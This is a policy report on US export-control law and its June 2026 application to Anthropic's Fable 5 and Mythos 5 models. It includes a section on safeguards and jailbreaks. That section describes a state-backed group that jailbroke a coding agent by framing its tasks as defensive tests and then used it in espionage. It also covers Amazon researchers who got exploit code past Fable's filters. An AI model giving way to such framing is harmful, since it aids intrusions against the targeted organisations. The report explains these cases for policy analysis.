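# Defining and measuring the national-security risk of frontier AI models for export control

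## What is an export control, and how can it apply to an AI model?

An export control is a government rule that forbids the transfer of certain goods, software or knowledge to other countries and to foreign persons, or allows it only under licence. Governments use these rules mainly to keep weapons, and the materials and know-how that help to make them, away from adversaries. For most of their history, the rules covered things like machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to the use of AI models by telling the American developer Anthropic that it needed licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that legal commentators saw this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier AI-related controls covered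 computer chips or copies of a model's files.

### The law and its vocabulary

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the executive. For most goods other than weapons, it did so through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act, in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, provides that the President "shall control" exports and assigns the daily work to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts on the President's behalf and consults the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls weapons under a separate regime, and another agency controls nuclear reactor equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.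 Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* describes export controls as controversial for decades because national security and export competitiveness conflict.

Under ECRA, an export includes shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner. An item can be a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes the information needed to develop, produce or use something. An engineer in the United States who emails a controlled design file to a colleague in Seoul has therefore exported it.

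A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For individuals, "foreign person" means anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that sets their scope, even a conversation or a look at a drawing counts as a release if it reveals the technology. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

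A reexport moves an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another, or releases its technology or source code abroad to a national of a third country. An in-country transfer changes the end user or the end use within a single foreign country, as when a hospital sells an imported scanner to an army laboratory. US controls can therefore still apply to an item long after it has left American possession.

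A licence is the government's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise prohibit. Commerce can attach conditions to a licence and can later suspend or revoke it. According to BIS's *Part 730*, a plain-language overview of the regulations, "a relatively small percentage" of exports and reexports need a licence application. This is because many items are not on any control list, others need a licence only for a few countries, and exceptions cover some of the rest.

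Under ECRA, a "dual-use" item has civilian applications as well as ones related to the military, terrorism, law enforcement or weapons of mass destruction. The EAR also cover purely civilian goods and some purely military ones, although people often call them the dual-use rules. When lawyers call an item "subject to the EAR", they mean only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on which kind of control applies.

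### Control by item, by end user and by end use

Control by item relies on a published list, the Commerce Control List, whose entries describe products in technical terms. A maker of precision lathes, for example, compares its machine's accuracy with the figures on the list to find the matching entry, then checks a chart of countries to see whether exporting it to the buyer's country requires a licence. The same lathe may need a licence for one customer but not for another. BIS defends the list's length by arguing that detailed parameters give exporters objective criteria, whereas broader, more subjective ones would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations.

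End-user controls depend on who receives the item. BIS maintains an Entity List of persons and addresses that it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A shop may not need a licence to send office laptops to a school abroad, but may need one to send the same laptops to a listed company in the same city.

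Control by end use depends on what the recipient will do with the item. A seller needs no licence to send laboratory glassware to a university teaching lab, but does need one if they know that the buyer will use it to develop biological weapons.

Only the controls on end users and end uses can restrict an item that is not on the list. BIS designates such items EAR99, meaning subject to the regulations but unlisted. *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, calls these controls "catch-all" because they impose a licence requirement where the item's classification and destination would not. They apply when the exporter knows of the prohibited use or user, or when BIS informs the exporter of it. BIS can inform the public at large, as it does through the Entity List, or write to one company in an "is-informed" letter. Under BIS's rules for these controls,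 notice takes effect immediately, so an exporter whose goods are already in transit may not proceed until it has a licence.

An AI model can therefore come under export control by either route. BIS can put it on the list. In January 2025, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the outgoing Biden administration created a list entry for the most advanced models whose developers keep their files private. The Trump administration rescinded the framework containing that entry in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, although BIS's April 2026 copy of Part 734 still included the clause on foreign-made models. Without a list entry, the government has to base controls on who would receive the model or what they would do with it, and the June 2026 order came as an is-informed letter.

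### What leaves the country when a model does

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the term to systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the system performs well. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Running a model means using its weights to do arithmetic on a user's text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

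A model's weights cost a lot to produce but take up little storage. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a consumer portable drive. Developers also keep many copies during training, on different machines and at different stages. Officials enforcing export controls can count jet engines, but counting is less useful for weights because people can copy them without manufacturing anything new.

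What a government or a developer can later take back depends on how the foreign user got the model.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and the customer sends requests over the internet, so the provider can still take protective measures after the customer signs up. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to tighten access as capability rises, lists monitoring, rate limits, detection of unusual activity, updates to the model's protections, revocation and complete withdrawal. Anthropic completely withdrew the affected models in June 2026, when it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. Withdrawal stops only future use, so a customer keeps any working attack code already obtained from the model. Whether hosted access is an export is also legally contested, since US practice had not generally treated foreign use of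 an online software service as one.

A developer can instead give the weights to a chosen recipient, such as a partner company or a research laboratory. This resembles a traditional export, with a named consignee and a contract, and the contract can require the recipient to delete its copy. However, nobody can confirm the deletion, because verifiable deletion of model weights is an unsolved problem, as *The Closing Window* points out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open models, recommends that developers of the riskier ones restrict downloads to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Such vetting makes a leak less likely, but the developer still cannot disable a copy after releasing it.

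The third possibility is publication, which produces an open-weight model that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this step irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the report considers a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that someone has saved or reposted. Downstream users can retrain the model for another purpose, shrink it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to other software and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge. Licence terms do little to stop them. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's terms expressly prohibited.

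BIS excludes published information and software from the EAR, apart from some encryption code. As the rules are written, then, a model released with open weights falls outside the licensing system at about the same time as its developer loses control of it. There are still good reasons to want such releases. MAIAM opposes them for the most dangerous models, but credits open weights with allowing private local use, reproducible research, independent auditing and adaptation to neglected languages, and with reducing dependence on a few large firms.

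*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against closing access to open models, concludes from older regimes that export controls work reasonably well when the object is material and traceable. Encryption software was neither material nor traceable. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s as if it were a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. The comparison with encryption is fair for published weights but much weaker for hosted access. Hosted access doesn't move anything material either, but the provider has an account and a log for each customer and can refuse further requests.

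### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Providers use safeguards to stop users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called filters that inspect its inputs and outputs, and use account checks to limit who may use the service or its more sensitive functions.

A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and it does not require tampering with software. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, the operators jailbroke the company's coding agent by presenting its tasks as defensive security tests. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage operation against roughly thirty organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

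A safeguard's effectiveness depends on who holds the model's weights. Filters and account checks run on the provider's servers, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them. It does include the model's trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can alter or remove those refusals with further training. A provider that learns of a jailbreak in a hosted model can change the service for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it.

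An official might want to measure what a model is capable of and what a user can actually get out of it. For open weights, it is prudent to go by the model's capabilities, because the safeguards may not last. For hosted access, the gap between the two measures can be wide, but the discovery of a single way around the safeguards can narrow it overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that such a discovery triggered the June 2026 order.

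### The questions in dispute

An exporter can look up the accuracy of the lathe in the earlier example, but a frontier model has no comparable figure. The same weights can be used to write marketing copy and attack code, so calling the model dual-use barely helps determine whether to control it. The government must decide what counts as risk. Risk might mean a dangerous capability, a capability that safeguards fail to contain, or only the harm that the model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

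Someone then has to determine that a particular model presents that risk. The Commerce Department holds the licensing power, but much of the knowledge about a model is held by its developer and by specialist testers such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. The developer also has a commercial interest in what is determined.

How BIS imposes a control also affects who can hold it accountable for its finding. Congress has delegated its power over exports to the President and the Commerce Department. When BIS exercises that power through the control list, legislators, competitors and foreign customers can all read the entry and object to it, whereas an is-informed letter goes to one company.

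## What did the United States do to two Anthropic models in June 2026?

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in dispute when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. In February 2026 the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events of June from interviews with people on several sides and describes a second dispute, over which foreign organisations could use Anthropic's strongest model.

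That model, Mythos, came out in April. It could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks, so Anthropic kept it from the public. Instead, the company offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial firms, and about 40 US software companies followed. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access, and the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications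 company at the government's request. SK Telecom, which other news accounts named as the firm, denied any link with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about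 the planned release several times and met no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call he had scheduled about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models. In Axios's more urgent account, Amazon called officials to share a report on a national-security threat, and at least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

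Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. The accounts of the phone calls therefore come only from anonymous sources. The evidence for the report itself is stronger, because Anthropic later confirmed that the government issued the order after learning of the report.

An administration official and an Anthropic source gave different accounts of Friday 12 June. The official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, attributes the 90-minute deadline to the Commerce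 letter. But by the Anthropic source's account, the deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and had switched both models off by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance and explained how to apply for a licence.

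On paper, the order imposed a licence requirement that did not apply to American users. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries from its most advanced models. In practice, the order extended the restrictions to people in allied countries and foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

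### The reason in the letter and the reason in the press

Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a provision of ECRA on emerging technology essential to national security. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he pointed to the risk of exploitation by foreign military intelligence, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Both reports can be right, since a letter can name a kind of misuse without offering facts about it. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

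The jailbreak explanation came from Anthropic, which wrote on the evening of 12 June that the letter contained no specific details and that its "understanding" was that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak. Unnamed officials then told reporters much the same. But a jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why Commerce also controlled Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and was available only to chosen partners. Concern about where Mythos might end up, as in the Korean case, fits that part of the order better, as well as the legal provision Lutnick cited. No published statement by Commerce shows how much each concern influenced the order.

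### Anthropic's defence

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic called the finding "narrow". The company distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which releases one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of harmful capabilities. It said that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed. It argued that recalling a commercial product on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer that way. Anthropic accepted that government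 should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

By 30 June Anthropic had learned that Fable 5 had identified a number of software vulnerabilities for the Amazon researchers and, in one case, had produced code demonstrating how to exploit one. In its first statement, Anthropic had mentioned only that the model identified "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". When Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material, GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration.

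Anthropic produced these results while defending its own product, though one outsider who saw the report partly supports them. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, received it from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. The comparison is good evidence that the particular outputs in the Amazon report added little risk, since people could already get them from weaker models. It is weaker evidence about what else a persistent attacker might have obtained from Fable with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it has not published the tests behind that claim in a form that others could repeat.

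One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national-security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Officials seem to have been judging the underlying model by what it could do if its safeguards failed, whereas Anthropic was judging what this one failure had let through. A source familiar with the government's thinking also faulted Anthropic's conduct, complaining of a "lack of seriousness" and saying that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

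Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei kept a low profile in the later negotiations and that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials.

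### Two limited releases on 26 June

Lutnick's second letter, dated Friday 26 June, went to Brown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 US companies and government agencies on the list. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to revisit the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

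Fable 5 remained under export control, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. That order makes sense if Commerce cared mostly about who was using the model, because it could check a hundred named institutions but not the general public. It makes less sense if Fable's filters were the only problem.

OpenAI began its own restricted release the same day. Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, had asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied and gave about 20 companies access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had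 "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, among others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected on X to "the government picking the customers".

GPT-5.6 performed strongly on cybersecurity tasks by OpenAI's measurements. On one test of exploiting software flaws, its top version, Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. OpenAI added that Sol had not autonomously produced a complete working attack on the browsers Chromium and Firefox under the conditions tested.

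After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called this a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", citing President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Formally, OpenAI had acted on a request, while Anthropic had acted on an order backed by penalties. But OpenAI was deciding how to respond two weeks after the administration had forced Anthropic's product off the market. One person familiar with the Anthropic case had already told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

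### The withdrawal of the controls, and what remained of them

Lutnick withdrew the controls on Tuesday 30 June. A licence was "no longer required" for export, reexport or in-country transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick also recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

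Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but reports on Mythos 5 conflicted. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that both models were back for users around the world, while MLex (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organisations. The primary statements resolve most of this conflict. Commerce's letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic confirmed this in its post of 30 June, but announced the return of Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations, under the approval of 26 June, and said that it was still working with the government to restore access for other domestic and international partners. A one-line update the next day, saying that access to both models "is now restored", probably explains the reports that both were back worldwide.

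After 30 June, therefore, export law no longer barred foreign partners from using Mythos 5, but Anthropic chose to withhold it from them. It had never offered the model to the public. It is harder to judge how free this choice was, because the company had just promised to work with the government on releases, and Lutnick had shown that he could impose a licence requirement within a day.

### Effects on customers, staff and allies

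Customers could not use Fable 5 from the night of 12 June until 1 July. One of them, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The model returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

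Anthropic's foreign staff could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence until 26 June, or Fable 5 until 30 June. The number of people affected is not public. The order did not cover the many foreign-born engineers who are citizens or permanent residents. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) therefore overstates the effect when it argues that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most engineers at US laboratories out of their own best models. Its reason is that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born.

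Little has been published about how allied governments were affected. Axios wrote that losing the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and Semafor wrote that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Neither named a government that had lost a particular defensive tool. Semafor also wrote that, as of 26 June, governments outside the United States still did not know when they would get access.

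The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted its borderless access. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser read these launches as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, because frontier models take a long time to build. Graylin and Rosenwasser also claim that the episode made users worldwide lose trust in American AI, which is plausible, but they cite no survey or sales figures to support it.

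Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

### The evidence, the test and the criterion for lifting

Bloomberg published Commerce's 12 June letter on 16 June; Commerce itself did not publish it. Earlier, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) had noted that the government had not published the order or the reason for it, and had urged Commerce to explain the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models shared the weakness. The leaked letter contained none of this information. The Amazon report is known only from descriptions by Anthropic, Moussouris and anonymous sources, none of whom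 reproduced it. House members who wrote to Commerce on 18 June relied on "publicly available accounts" of the order, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

There is also no public sign that the two models failed any test. The official who spoke of a bar set by Mythos did not say how to measure another model against it. In the second letter, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that an item reaches someone other than its approved user, but the published quotations include no method or result. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review.

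Developers had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak either. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would probably score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools, if Anthropic's tests are right. But Anthropic drew up the proposal after the event, so it is not evidence of the standard Commerce applied in June.

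The criterion for lifting the controls is just as unclear. According to people familiar with the talks, officials had told Anthropic that the controls would end once they had resolved their security concerns. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not define the term. He may have been satisfied by the new filter, the promises about future releases, or the technical staff and computing power that Anthropic offered for joint research with the government. If, as Anthropic says, the testers at CAISI found both the old safeguards and the new ones "extraordinarily strong", the old ones were probably not the obstacle, and the promises or the offer may have mattered more. Another developer could not tell from the three letters which of these measures it would have to provide.

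## What risk must a government show before it restricts an export?

Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on two legal tests. The first, from ECRA, concerns technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The second, from the EAR, concerns the risk that an item ends up with foreign military intelligence. Both operate under ECRA's opening statement of policy. Congress passed ECRA in 2018 and BIS wrote the military-intelligence rule in 2021, before any company sold a model like Mythos.

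To see what each provision demands, suppose that an American company sells a model that finds flaws in software. The weights stay on the company's servers, and anyone in the world can subscribe with a payment card. Subscribers include a Toronto hospital that uses the model to check its own systems and a Russian military intelligence officer who signed up under a false name.

### The limits in ECRA's statement of policy

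Under section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, US policy is to use export controls only after "full consideration" of the economic impact and "only to the extent necessary". The security aim is to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security. Officials can also restrict an item when necessary to further US foreign policy significantly or to meet an international obligation.

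Congress then listed the purposes that controls may serve. Several concern weapons, terrorism and hostile military programmes. The one that comes closest to covering cyber-attacks is stopping the use of items in activities "undertaken specifically to cause significant interference with or disruption of critical infrastructure". Others are broader, such as preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights.

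Much of the rest of section 4811 favours restraint. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect American leadership in science and industry. Congress recognised that unilateral US controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and it told officials to use such controls only to protect specific US interests. The system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", but also flexible enough to meet new threats.

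Under the last paragraph, officials may use their powers only to further "all of the objectives" in the ten before it. Read literally, this would require every control to promote competitiveness and transparency as well as security, which few controls could do. A more workable reading is that officials must consider all ten paragraphs. But Congress did not say how to weigh them against one another, what evidence officials need, or how sure they must be.

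The hypothetical model could meet the security ground, because an intelligence service that finds flaws faster can break into more networks. But the hospital's subscription adds nothing to anyone's military potential. The "only to the extent necessary" limit therefore supports restricting some customers but not others, if the company can tell them apart.

### Technologies "essential" to national security

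Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the provision on emerging technology, grew out of a reform of how the government reviews foreign investment, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). Congress wanted officials to identify important technologies early and to regulate their release to foreigners through any kind of deal, including a sale, a joint venture or a shareholding.

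Section 4817 requires the President to lead a continuing process, with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to US national security and are not already on certain lists of critical technologies in the law on foreign investment. The section does not define "emerging", "foundational" or "essential".

Congress was more specific about the evidence. The agencies must draw on public information, classified intelligence, the government's reviews of foreign investments and the advice of Commerce's expert committees, and they must give the public a chance to comment. They must also take three factors into account:

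- the development of such technologies in foreign countries;
- the effect that export controls may have on their development in the United States;
- how effective the controls would be at limiting their spread to foreign countries.

In a law-review article, Cremean (2026) treats economic considerations as a restraint on this power. This restraint is fairly loose, because Congress did not weight the factors or say that an unfavourable finding on any of them rules out a control.

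Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must establish "appropriate controls", which can include an interim control imposed by notifying one company. At this stage, the Secretary must consider the potential end uses and end users, along with existing lists of restricted countries, in deciding how strict to be. At a minimum, Commerce must generally require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

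Two exceptions in section 4817 could matter to a company that sells subscriptions. First, Commerce can choose whether to require a licence for a finished item that the seller generally makes available to its customers. Second, Commerce may not use section 4817 to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions. Section 1702(b) protects "informational materials". This limit applies when Commerce relies on section 4817, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as one that the EAR lack. The customer that sued over Fable 5 has argued that the model and its outputs are informational materials.

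The word "essential" is an awkward fit for the flaw-finding model because it describes how much a technology matters to the United States, not how dangerous it would be in someone else's hands. The model might be essential because American hospitals and power companies need it to repair their systems, but that alone would be no reason to keep it from the hospital in Toronto.

The three factors are closer to a test of whether withholding the model would help. There is some recent evidence on foreign development. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most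 serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5.

If the hypothetical model is only about as good as Kimi K3, the Russian officer can download a substitute and the control achieves little. If it matches the best American models, the control denies him something he can't easily get elsewhere. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary subscriber would get. Woodward and Rogoyski also think the gap is narrowing. If so, a July finding could be out of date by the following spring.

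The factor on American development counts against a worldwide control, because the company would lose foreign revenue and, under the deemed export rule, might have to keep its own foreign engineers away from the model. An official could reasonably conclude that the control justifies these drawbacks, or that it doesn't, and cite section 4817 for either conclusion.

The process also suits broad fields of technology better than individual AI models. Congress told one of Commerce's expert committees to look for technologies that may develop over five or ten years, but a company may replace a model within months. One company's model is a product rather than a field of technology, and if the agencies instead identify "AI models that find software flaws" as the technology, they cover every competitor's models of that kind too.

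The fit is even worse because ECRA treats information as technology only if it is needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the June letter did not identify the items for which Anthropic's models were necessary. It is hard to think of such an item in the case of the Toronto hospital, which receives a list of faults in its own systems.

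### An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use

BIS created its military-intelligence controls in January 2021 through an interim rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. They appear in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which is section 744.22 of the EAR.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that an item is intended, even partly, for a military-intelligence end use or end user in the countries concerned. BIS can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence for specific transactions because there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," such a use or user, even if the exporter knows nothing about the risk. BIS has not defined "unacceptable" or listed the evidence it must have to make this finding.

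The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two groups of countries under separate US restrictions. The rule names Cuban, Iranian, North Korean and Syrian agencies in those groups. Foreign policy can change the list, though BIS left Cambodia on it after ending the country's arms-embargo designation in February 2026. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, President Trump announced in July that he intended to remove Syria from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which could eventually take Syria out of the rule.

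A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. BIS's examples include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The rule also covers these bodies when they operate abroad, as in a GRU office in Vienna.

BIS defined the end use more narrowly, as developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing weapons and certain other military items in support of such an organisation, or building something into those items. Breaking into a power company with ordinary computers might not qualify. But a risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence end user is enough, whatever that user plans to do with it.

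This test differs from the one in section 4817, which depends on whether a technology is essential to US national security. If the company sold its model only to hospitals that it had inspected in person, the technology would be just as essential, but the risk of it reaching the GRU would mostly disappear. An exporter that knowingly sold the GRU ordinary accounting software would need a licence under section 744.22, even though nobody would call that software essential.

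The subscription service is a harder case. The company sees only a name, a payment card and an internet address for the Russian officer, so it probably lacks the knowledge that would oblige it to apply for a licence. BIS would have to act instead, but its power covers only "specific exports". It can name the buyer and the shipment when the export is a machine tool, but it can't name a subscriber whom nobody has identified, so it must either leave the service alone or treat every foreign subscriber as a possible route to the GRU.

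BIS reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for the GRU, but under the second choice the rule's terms would apply the same presumption to the hospital because of a subscriber in Moscow with whom it has no dealings. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence about the Anthropic models gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but describes a worldwide licence requirement on that ground, reaching every foreign person, as "without precedent".

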